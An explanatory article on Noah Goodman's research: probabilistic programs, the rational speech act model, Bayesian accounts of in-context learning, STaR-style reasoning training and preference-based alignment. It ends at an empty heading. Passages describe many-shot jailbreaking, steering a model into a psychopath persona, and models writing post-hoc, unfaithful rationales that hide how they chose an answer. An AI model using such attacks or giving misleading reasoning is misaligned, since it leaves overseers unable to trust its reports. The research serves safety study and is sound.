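# Noah Goodman of Stanford: probabilistic models of thought, self-taught reasoning and AI alignment

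## Who is Noah Goodman, and how did he model thought and language as programs?

Noah D. Goodman is a cognitive scientist who builds mathematical models of how people reason and use language, and has more recently applied similar ideas to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Stanford University lists him as Professor of Psychology and of Computer Science. He came to psychology from mathematics. His curriculum vitae lists degrees in mathematics and physics from the University of Arizona in 1997 and a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Texas at Austin in 2003. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a postdoctoral researcher in 2005 and moved to Stanford as an assistant professor in 2010. At Stanford he runs the Computation and Cognition Lab. He later co-wrote STaR, a method for training a language model on its own written reasoning, and has since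 worked at Google DeepMind and the start-up humans&.

### Programs that make random choices

Much everyday thinking is inference from incomplete evidence. Someone who sees wet grass in the morning guesses that it rained, and becomes less sure on learning that the sprinkler ran overnight. Probability theory describes how such beliefs should change, and by the time Goodman reached MIT, some cognitive scientists were using it to model how people actually reason. But they described each model in a mixture of prose and equations, then had to write its inference procedure by hand. In *Church* (2008), Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues proposed a single programming language for all such models. They named it after the logician Alonzo Church and based it on Lisp, an old family of languages in which programs can treat other programs as data.

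A Church program is an ordinary program that can also make random choices. The simplest random choice is `flip`, which returns true or false like a coin toss. Two runs of the same program may therefore end differently, and the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its choices. This type of program is called a probabilistic program, and it describes a probability distribution over its possible runs. The programmer uses it to describe how some part of the world produces what we see. For example, a program can model rain and a sprinkler that each occur on some days, either of which can wet the grass.

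Inference works by conditioning, which means keeping only the program runs that agree with an observation and finding what else is likely in them. Church's `query` operation does this by taking a program and a test and sampling from the runs that pass.

Take a program that flips three fair coins. It has eight equally likely runs, and the first coin lands heads in four of them, so the chance of heads on the first coin is 1/2. Now suppose we learn that at least two of the coins are heads. Only four runs agree with that: HHH, HHT, HTH and THH. The first coin is heads in three of the four, so its chance rises to 3/4, although the observation did not single out the first coin. WebPPL, a later language that Goodman developed with Andreas Stuhlmüller, brings the same approach to JavaScript, and models written in it run in a web browser. The whole example fits in a few lines:

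```
var model = function() {
  var a = flip(0.5), b = flip(0.5), c = flip(0.5)
  condition(a + b + c >= 2)
  return a
}
Infer({method: 'enumerate', model: model})
```

Coin flips don't need a special language, but Church becomes useful as models grow. In the wet-grass example, a program that flipped a new coin each time it checked Tuesday's weather could find both rain and no rain on the same Tuesday, so Church lets programs store a random choice and reuse it. If the frequency of rain is unknown, the modeller can make it a random choice too and condition on several days of observations. The same `query` then estimates the frequency, so no one has to derive a new inference procedure.

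Goodman and colleagues also modelled planning as a program. In their example, a player moves forward one step at a time and wants to get past position 5. The player can cheat by going on a red light, with a 0.7 risk of being sent back to the start. The program picks actions at random, simulates what follows, and conditions on the player getting a reward. The simulated player cheated often near the start, where there was little to lose, and less often close to the goal. This kind of model can also be run in reverse to infer people's likely goals from their actions, a use Goodman took up later.

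### Why exact answers become expensive

Listing every possible run works for three coins, but thirty coins have more than a billion runs, and a program that calls itself may have no upper limit on the number. Rejection sampling avoids the listing by running the program repeatedly and discarding the runs that fail the test. With the three coins, half the runs pass. But if the observation is the exact sequence of twenty fair flips, only about one run in a million matches it. Goodman and colleagues wrote a rejection sampler in a few lines of Church itself, and acknowledged that it would often be intractable.

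They used an approximate method, a version of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. It starts from one run that agrees with the observation, changes a single random choice, recomputes whatever depends on that choice, and accepts or rejects the new run. The acceptance rule ensures that, over time, the algorithm visits each run in proportion to its conditional probability. In the coin example, suppose it starts at HHT. Re-flipping the second coin may give HTT, which fails the test, so the algorithm stays at HHT. Re-flipping the third may give HHH, which passes, so the algorithm moves there. After many steps it has spent about equal time in each of the four permitted runs, and the first coin has been heads about three quarters of the time.

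The method avoids discarding a million runs for every useful one, but successive samples resemble each other, so a short chain of them can mislead. Even finding a first run that fits the evidence may be hard. The 2008 implementation was too slow for typical machine-learning work, according to its makers. Pyro, a language built at Uber and described in a 2019 paper Goodman co-wrote, added deep learning. Its probabilistic programs can include neural networks, which can also learn to approximate the answers that conditioning would give.

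### Language as reasoning about a speaker

Church allows one `query` inside another, which Goodman and colleagues suggested as a way to represent one agent reasoning about another. Conversation requires this kind of reasoning. If a colleague says that some of the students passed, most people conclude that some failed, because a speaker who knew that all had passed would have said "all". The philosopher Paul Grice had described such inferences informally. *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) expressed one simple case mathematically. This approach became known as the rational speech act (RSA) model, in which a listener works out meaning by reasoning about why a sensible speaker chose those words.

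The model has three layers. In the formulas below, *r* is an object the speaker might mean, *w* is a word, and |*w*| is the number of objects in view that the word fits.

**Literal listener:** L₀(*r* | *w*) = 1/|*w*| if *w* is true of *r*, and 0 otherwise.

**Speaker:** S(*w* | *r*) ∝ exp( α · [log L₀(*r* | *w*) − D(*w*)] )

The **pragmatic listener** computes L₁(*r* | *w*) = S(*w* | *r*) · P(*r*) / Σ S(*w* | *r*′) · P(*r*′), where the sum is over all objects *r*′ in view.

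The literal listener knows what words mean and spreads belief evenly over the objects a word fits. The speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the right object, minus a penalty D(*w*) for saying the word. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favours the better word. The pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer the object, weighing how likely the speaker would be to say the word for each object by P(*r*), the prior probability of that object coming up. If D(*w*) is zero for every word and α is 1, the speaker chooses among true words in proportion to 1/|*w*|.

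In one example, a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker can use one word. "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects, while "circle" and "green" each fit one. The speaker's choices are as follows.

| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

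A pragmatic listener initially thinks all three objects are equally likely, then hears "blue". In the "blue" column, the blue square has weight 1/2 and the blue circle 1/3, which become probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5 when scaled to add up to one. The listener favours the square because someone who meant the circle had a better word available. This preference strengthens as α increases. At α = 2 the blue square gets 5/7, and its probability approaches 1 as α grows without limit.

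To test the model, Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online and showed them sets of three objects that varied in two of three features (colour, shape and texture). The sets covered seven patterns of overlap. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. A second group of 263 saw a word and bet on which object it referred to. The remaining 276 learned only that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word, and their bets on the object measured P(*r*), how much each object stood out.

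The model's predictions correlated with the average bets on words (r = 0.98) and on objects (r = 0.99). How much an object stood out did not by itself predict the listeners' bets (r = 0.19).

These numbers are striking for a model with no parameters tuned to the data, but part of the agreement comes from easy cases. When a word fits only one object, any listener who knows English will bet on that object. With predictions of 0 and 100 removed, the correlation fell to 0.87, which is still high. A listener who ignored the speaker and only combined literal meaning with how much each object stands out would also often bet much as RSA predicts. In the example above, that listener would give the blue square 50 per cent, while RSA predicts 60. Frank and Goodman did not report how well this simpler listener fits the data, so the experiment supports the theory's account of speakers more firmly than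 its account of listeners.

Averages can also hide differences between people. A mean bet of 60 could come from people who all bet about 60, or from some who reason about the speaker and others who do not. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (2016) therefore compares an RSA model in which everyone reasons the same way with a model that mixes different types of reasoner.

### Were the models fitted after the fact?

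The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both at New York University, thought the success of such models depended a good deal on their builders' choices. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013), they argued that researchers reported the tasks on which people look rational but left out similar tasks on which people do not, and that researchers could pick, after seeing the data, whichever probabilistic model fit each task.

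Marcus and Davis took their clearest example about tasks from intuitive physics. Another group had explained people's judgments about whether a tower of blocks would fall by assuming that people know Newtonian mechanics but see the blocks imprecisely. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which involve the same principles. It predicted that people would always answer correctly, but many adults and children get balance-beam problems wrong.

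Marcus and Davis's complaint about model choice included RSA. In Frank and Goodman's model, a speaker referring to the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. Under standard decision theory, the speaker would always choose the best option, "circle". When Marcus and Davis recalculated the predictions under that rule, the close fit disappeared. They also objected to the wording of the experiment, which told people that they "should divide" an imaginary $100 between the words. People given that instruction may spread their money even if they would always say "circle" in conversation. Marcus and Davis suspected that everyone would have answered "circle" to a plain question, but they didn't test this.

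Goodman and five co-authors, including Frank and Tenenbaum, replied in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis conceded the reply's best point, that work on RSA had used the same graded choice rule throughout. They thought its defence of the word "optimal", that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", sidestepped the problem. They argued that their wider complaint still stood because Bayesian models of other abilities used other rules and nobody had offered a principle for choosing between them.

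This concession greatly weakens the charge that RSA's rule was picked after the fact, because later data can contradict a rule that a research programme keeps from one experiment to the next. The RSA speaker also approaches winner-take-all as α grows, so the disagreement is partly about how consistent speakers are, which experiments can measure. Marcus and Davis did establish that a good fit at α = 1 cannot show that people are optimal, since a speaker who says "blue" a third of the time when "circle" is available could do better.

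They also raised a problem that the choice rule does not address. RSA assumes that the listener knows which words the speaker was choosing between. Suppose the listener in the worked example believes that the speaker does not know the word "circle". The only way to refer to the blue circle is then "blue", and the same arithmetic gives the circle 2/3 and the square 1/3. The prediction reverses even though the objects and equations are the same. An experimenter can fix the list of words in a laboratory, but the basic model does not specify where the list comes from in ordinary conversation.

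### Bayesian models of language models

Some of these difficulties are smaller when the subject is a neural network. Psychologists have no full record of a person's experience, so they must estimate or assume what that person expects. Researchers who train a network know every example it has seen and can repeat the training under different conditions. In 2025 Goodman co-wrote two papers that apply Bayesian models to in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

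Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small Transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, on artificial tasks. In one task, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network has to predict the next ball. It can memorize the urns and infer which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the mix of colours from the balls drawn so far, which also works for new urns. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training data, but the strategy takes a longer description, which has to include every urn.

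The researchers treated training as a contest between these two strategies. The log-odds of memorizing over generalizing depend on how much better memorizing predicts the data, minus a penalty for its extra complexity. Early in training the penalty is larger, so the network generalizes. As evidence accumulates, the predictive advantage grows and can outweigh the penalty, and the network then shifts to memorizing.

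The formula also predicts that as the number of urns increases, the training time before the switch grows more than proportionally, and the experiments matched this prediction. The team fitted three parameters to some training conditions and tested the formula on others, which helps guard against the after-the-fact fitting that Marcus and Davis had criticized. The researchers still chose the candidate strategies themselves, and they picked settings where two strategies explain nearly everything. They also had to estimate each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data, which is a rough measure of how hard it is for a Transformer to implement.

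Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, moved to full-sized language models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. They compared two ways of changing a model's behaviour without retraining it. One is to fill the prompt with examples, here up to 128 yes-or-no questions answered in the character of, say, a psychopath. The other is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the numbers inside the network as it runs. In their account the examples act as evidence for the persona, while steering changes the prior, the starting odds. The two effects then add:

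log-odds of the persona = *b* + *a* · *m* + γ · *N*ᵏ

Here *b* stands for the starting odds, *m* is the strength of the steering, *N* is the number of examples, and *k* is below 1 because each further example counts for less. The constants *a*, *b*, γ and *k* come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. When the sum crosses zero, the persona becomes the more likely source of the answer. Probability follows an S-shaped curve in the log-odds, so a small change near that point can flip the model's behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues could predict how many examples were needed to reach this point at a given steering strength, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed values.

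The formula has a direct use in AI safety. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of behaviour the model was trained to avoid, relies on the same sudden shift, and developers can use the formula to estimate where it will come. So far the formula has worked for concepts with two sides, such as having a persona or not, and for one method of building the steering vector. Very strong steering breaks the pattern, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula also describes average behaviour better than individual responses, and the researchers leave open how the network carries out anything like Bayesian updating internally.

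## How can a language model teach itself to reason?

The Bayesian papers describe how a language model responds to the examples in its prompt. Another line of Goodman's work trains the model on reasoning that it wrote. Language models often answer hard questions better when they first write a rationale, meaning the steps that lead to the answer. In 2022 developers had two main ways to get a model to do this. They could fine-tune it on thousands of human-written rationales, which were expensive to collect, or they could put a few worked examples in the prompt, which was cheap but usually less accurate than fine-tuning on answers alone. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), introduced a method that needs only about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers.

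### The STaR loop

1. Put the worked examples in the prompt and have the model write a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for a new rationale. If this one reaches the correct answer, keep it, but delete the hint from the training example.
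4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

Step 3 is rationalization. Step 4 starts from the original model every time, which reduces overfitting. Nobody reads the rationales, so the final answer is the only test of the reasoning.

The loop looks like ordinary fine-tuning with a filter, but it is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. Let *x* be a question, and let *r* and *ŷ* be the rationale and answer that the model produces. The reward *R* is 1 if *ŷ* is correct and 0 if not. The goal is to maximize the expected reward over all questions:

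*J* = Σ E(*R*)

For a single question, this is just the probability that the model answers correctly. To raise *J*, training has to know how it changes as the model's weights change. The expectation is a sum over possible outputs, each with probability *p*, and calculus gives ∇*p* = *p* · ∇log *p*. The gradient is therefore

∇*J* = Σ E( *R* · ∇log *p*(*r*, *ŷ* | *x*) )

*R* is zero when the answer is wrong, so the output adds nothing to the sum, just as STaR leaves it out of the training set. For a right answer, the remaining term is the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning follows to make a text more likely. Fine-tuning on the filtered outputs therefore approximates a policy gradient, the standard reinforcement learning method of making rewarded outputs more likely. It is only an approximation because STaR takes the model's most likely output instead of sampling at random, and makes many updates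 on the same batch of data.

The formula also shows why the loop stalls without step 3, since a question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing. Rationalization changes where the rationales come from. Normally the model draws them from *p*(*r* | *x*), the rationales it would write after seeing the question. With the hint, it aims at *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*), the rationales that are likely given both the question and the correct answer *y*. Bayes' rule connects the two:

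*p*(*r* | *x*, *y*) = *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)

This method conditions on the answer, as a probabilistic program conditions on an observation. Step 2 does so by rejection sampling, which fails when correct answers are too rare. With the hint, the model doesn't have to reach a correct answer by chance, but its reasoning only roughly follows the true conditional distribution, because it writes whatever seems plausible after seeing the answer.

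### What STaR achieved in 2022

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
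| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger that scored 73.0%. The comparison probably favors STaR slightly, because the team reported its best result on the development set. These scores are low by today's standards, but they showed that a model could improve more by training on its own filtered reasoning than on the answers alone.

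Rationalization helped much less on GSM8K, where it supplied only 0.5% of the training questions. It made a clearer difference on addition problems. GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with rationalization. Without it, the model had to master each number length before making progress on the next.

The method needs a model that already does better than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not learn this way even on arithmetic. Questions with few possible answers cause a different problem, because lucky guesses pass the filter even when the reasoning is bad. One CommonsenseQA question asked where a small dog would bark at a squirrel that had run home. The model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". STaR would train on this useless argument because the answer is right. Sampling more varied rationales made this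 problem worse, and in arithmetic the written steps became nonsensical.

Newer models gain less from the basic STaR recipe. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of STaR on competition maths with six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 percentage points to a gain of 3.7, and the Llama models' accuracy barely changed. They also argue that training only on correct reasoning makes models overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.27 in Qwen-3-4B but shrank slightly in Qwen-3-8B.

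### Quiet-STaR: a thought after every token

STaR needs questions with known answers, and most text has none. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) replaced the answer with the text that comes next. If a short rationale helps the model predict the next few words of a web page, training makes that kind of rationale more likely.

The model reads ordinary web text and writes a hidden thought after every token (a word or piece of a word). Generating these thoughts one by one would take too long, so the method generates them in parallel, each without access to the others. Two special tokens mark where a thought begins and ends, and the model learns how to use them.

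Early in training the thoughts are mostly noise and would spoil the predictions. A small added network, the mixing head, therefore decides how much weight to give the prediction made after the thought and how much to give the one made without it. The model writes several thoughts at each position, and each thought *t* earns a reward for beating their average:

reward(*t*) = log *p*(following text | *t*) − log *p̄*(following text)

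Here *p* is the mixed prediction after thought *t*, and *p̄* is its average over the thoughts at that position. The following text covers several tokens, so that a thought is rewarded for helping with the meaning and not just the next word. The team ignored negative rewards because training was more stable without them.

The team trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on maths-heavy web pages, then tested it without any training on the test tasks. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, and longer thoughts helped more. Training on general web text instead gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%.

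Thinking barely improved prediction of the average token and helped mainly with hard ones, such as the name of the theorem that a proof needs next. The method takes a lot of computation because the model writes a thought before every token, including the easy ones. Visible reasoning also improved GSM8K results far more than hidden thoughts did. When the original Mistral wrote out its steps and took a majority vote over eight attempts, it solved 40.6% of a sample of 128 problems. Adding hidden thoughts raised this to 47.7%, or about nine more problems.

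### Why some models improve and others stall

By 2025 reinforcement learning was producing much larger gains, but not in every model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners: Four Habits of Highly Effective STaRs*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, including Goodman, (2025) compared two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both were trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started at a similarly low level, but after the same 250 steps of training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

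The researchers looked for four behaviours in the rationales:

- **Verification** is checking a result.
- **Backtracking** is dropping an approach that is failing.
- **Subgoal setting** is breaking the problem into steps.
- **Backward chaining** is working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, which might explain its success or might be a side effect of some other advantage. To find out, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, briefly fine-tuned Llama on them, a step they call priming, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The primed Llama improved as much as Qwen. Priming with blank or placeholder reasoning left it at 30–35%, so extra length was not the cause. Solutions with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

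This is good evidence of cause, but these comparisons cannot separate the effect of the four behaviours from that of fluent reasoning in general. The blank controls contained no reasoning, and every behavioural set included backtracking. A further experiment partly addresses this. The team took mathematical web pages that were either rich or poor in the behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets in the same format, and trained Llama further on one or the other. Llama caught up with the small Qwen model only when trained on the rich set. The results still come from one game and two small models, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other behaviours to help on other tasks.

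### From STaR to today's reasoning models

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. One reason, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a program can check a maths answer or run code, so training no longer depends only on human judgments. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the objective as the expected value of a reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which is the same as STaR's *J*.

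The newer methods pursue it differently. They keep training the current model on fresh attempts, and they make wrong attempts less likely instead of just discarding them. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model tries each problem several times and each attempt receives a score:

*A* = (*R* − average *R*) / (standard deviation of *R* + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If one attempt in four succeeds, it scores about +1.7 and the other three score about −0.6 each. If all four fail, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This is the same limitation that led to rationalization. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by adding a few solutions from a teacher model.

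STaR clearly influenced later research. Gandhi and colleagues list it among the early work on training language models to reason by reinforcement learning, and Yeom and colleagues still used it as a baseline in 2026. Goodman and others also adapted its loop in STaR-GATE, which trains a model to ask clarifying questions. STaR's influence on commercial models is harder to establish. A commercial model with the same training objective may not derive from STaR, because its developers could have started from expert iteration, a 2017 reinforcement learning technique that STaR itself drew on.

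### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

One objection is that such training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will almost always fail on a single try, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the original even when both get many tries.

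With more attempts at each problem, the original models caught up with the trained ones and then overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid rationale for 24 of them.

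Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located the change more precisely by comparing a small Qwen model before and after training. Training raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The researchers let the untrained model write the solutions, and used the trained model's choice only where the two preferred different next tokens. They differed at about 4% of positions, and substituting the trained model's choices there recovered 90.5% of the gain. Even forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The untrained model can evidently write most of a good solution. But making it favour its own most likely outputs more strongly did not recover the gain, so training had changed some of its decisions, not just made it more consistent.

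Other experiments found abilities that did look new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models individual functions and then used reinforcement learning to teach them to combine functions, which the models had not seen done. They report that the skill carried over to a different task, and that ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce it. In *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, the trained agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. But sixteen is a small number for this comparison, since Yue and colleagues often saw base models catch up only after tens or hundreds of attempts. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) gives stronger evidence because the trained model's lead lasted up to 512 attempts, provided the model had learned the component skills beforehand.

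Knowing the component skills is not always enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models go from two-part problems to longer ones, but achieved nothing when earlier training had included no combined problems. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, then rewarded them for carrying out sequences of both. Before reinforcement learning, all three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any combined test problem in 64 attempts. Afterward, two still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48%. According to the training logs, Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems occasionally, so there were some correct answers to reward.

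With 100 examples of combined operations, one of the stalled models, Qwen3-1.7B, went from solving 6% of problems to 45% on a single attempt, and from 18% to 48% within 64 attempts. These are toy tasks, but the results suggest that the two camps are often studying models in different starting states. If a base model already solves a problem now and then, training mostly makes it reliable. If it succeeds very rarely, training can bring the problem within practical reach for the first time, but if it never succeeds, it needs outside help. Cai and colleagues found the same on real maths problems. Their teacher's solutions raised the share solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

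The objection is therefore partly right, because this training does depend on what the base model can already do. But one success in thousands of attempts should not count as an ability the model already had, because nobody could use a model that succeeds so rarely.

### Do the rationales show how the model reached its answer?

A rationale is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. STaR cannot guarantee this because it rewards only the answer. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a model could choose an answer immediately and then write a justification for it, so it could choose in a biased way while giving unbiased reasons. Rationalization adds to this concern because it trains the model on arguments built backwards from a known answer but presented as if the model had reasoned its way to it. STaR's gains over training on answers alone show that writing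 rationales helps on average, but they don't show that any particular rationale is faithful.

Quiet-STaR's ethics statement repeats the warning that a model's stated reasoning may not represent its internal processing. It adds that nothing in the method prevents harmful or biased reasoning if it proves useful. Biased reasoning could prove useful because the method rewards thoughts that improve predictions, and much of the text on the web is biased.

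More recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on answers has not solved the problem. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined whether a model's rationales affect its answers, and whether a second model can work out the answer from the rationale alone. Rewarding correct answers did not ensure either. The Countdown experiments give a small example of reasoning becoming harder to check. Early in training, Qwen explained in words why an attempt had failed. Later it tried one combination after another until one worked, without writing down how it judged them.

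## How has he tried to align models with people's values and principles?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act on what people want or value, which is hard when nobody has written those values down. A system can try to infer them from behaviour, as a social network does when it uses past clicks to choose what to show. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose their best option apart from random slips, and looks for preferences that would explain their choices. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected that many human mistakes are systematic. For example, a smoker may want to quit but still smoke every day. A system that treats each cigarette as the smoker's best choice may correctly predict the next one but be wrong about what the smoker values.

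### Inferring preferences from flawed choices

In their main example, Alice sets out for lunch on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but the route passes a donut shop, and she eats there instead. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. A good planner would therefore not have taken her path, whichever food they preferred.

Evans and colleagues explained it with hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* sets how impatient the person is. The discount is steep at first and then flattens, so a preference can reverse as a temptation gets close. Suppose *k* is 1, a donut is worth 10 when eaten and −6 one step later, and the cafe meal is worth 6 when eaten and 6 one step later. The meal is better overall, by 12 to 4, but how strongly it attracts Alice depends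 on where she is.

| Alice's position | Pull of the donut | Pull of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 4 steps from the donut shop and 6 from the cafe | 10/5 − 6/6 = 1.0 | 6/7 + 6/8 ≈ 1.6 |
| At the donut shop, 2 steps from the cafe | 10/1 − 6/2 = 7.0 | 6/3 + 6/4 = 3.5 |

Alice is naive, meaning she expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now. Beth has the same tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A false belief could also explain Beth's detour. If it leads past a noodle shop that has closed, she may have wanted noodles, thought the shop was open, and settled for the cafe.

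The researchers wrote these planners as probabilistic programs and conditioned on the path a person took. This gave them a joint probability distribution over the person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness. In one test, the same person made three trips, choosing donuts twice and taking Beth's detour to the cafe once. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The full model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe.

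Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also chose the cafe. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split, but even that would suggest that people do more than count choices. When 120 others were told that the walker knew the area and had gone to the cafe before, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's and Beth's paths. People without that information more often suggested false beliefs or different tastes.

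These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but they cannot show that it finds true preferences, because the walkers were invented. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard than human guesses. The modeller also has to list the possible errors in advance, and any error missing from the list will still look like a preference or noise. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study one such case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), that of a person who is still learning how to get what they want. They prove that some inference methods work for such a learner and that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

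An assistant can also learn a person's preferences by asking about them. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used the STaR loop to teach a model to do this. The model questions another model that plays a person with hidden preferences, and the training keeps questions that raise the probability of a good answer for that person. After training, the model's answers beat the original model's on most tasks.

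### SAMI: learning to follow a constitution

Developers also want models to follow general principles, such as being helpful without causing harm. They usually teach this with large numbers of human judgments about which of two responses is better. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) tried to do without those judgments. They suspected that a model trained only to predict text already has a weak link between a written principle and the behaviour that fits it, and their method, SAMI, strengthens that link.

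1. A language model, the principle writer, writes some principles and the opposite of each. For example, the opposite of answering with depth and clarity is answering vaguely.
2. Combining these gives several constitutions, or written sets of principles. Two principles and their opposites make four: helpful and harmless, helpful but not harmless, harmless but not helpful, and neither.
3. For each query, the target model writes one response under each of two constitutions.
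4. Fine-tuning makes each response more likely under its own constitution than under the other one.
5. The process repeats with the improved model writing the responses. As in STaR, each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original model.

The aim is to increase the mutual information between constitution and response, a measure of how much knowing one tells you about the other. Computing it exactly would mean considering every possible response, so SAMI raises a lower bound instead. For a query *x*, constitutions *c*₁ to *c*ₖ and the response *y*ⱼ that the model π wrote under *c*ⱼ, the bound is

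I(*Y*; *C* | *x*) ≥ E[ (1/*K*) Σⱼ log( π(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *c*ⱼ) / *m*ⱼ ) ]

where *K* is the number of constitutions and *m*ⱼ is the average probability of *y*ⱼ under all *K* of them.

Suppose there are two constitutions, and a response has probability 0.08 under its own and 0.02 under the other. The average is 0.05, so the response contributes ln(0.08/0.05) = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. A response that is equally likely under both contributes nothing. The maximum contribution is ln 2, about 0.69, which occurs when the response has zero probability under the other constitution. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but the contribution depends only on the ratio between the two.

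With the same numbers, someone who sees the response and both constitutions, and at first considers each equally likely, should give the right one a probability of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 80%. The pragmatic listener in the RSA model does the same calculation, so SAMI in effect trains a speaker whose responses let a listener work out which constitution it was given.

The full objective averages this comparison with a second one, which measures whether a constitution makes its own response more likely than the other response. If the other response has a probability of 0.04 under the first constitution, this second term is ln(0.08/0.06), about 0.29, and the average of the two terms is about 0.38. Using both terms makes the estimate more stable.

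The objective does not favour a good principle over its opposite. The model learns to follow either, and the user then supplies the constitution they want.

### Did SAMI work?

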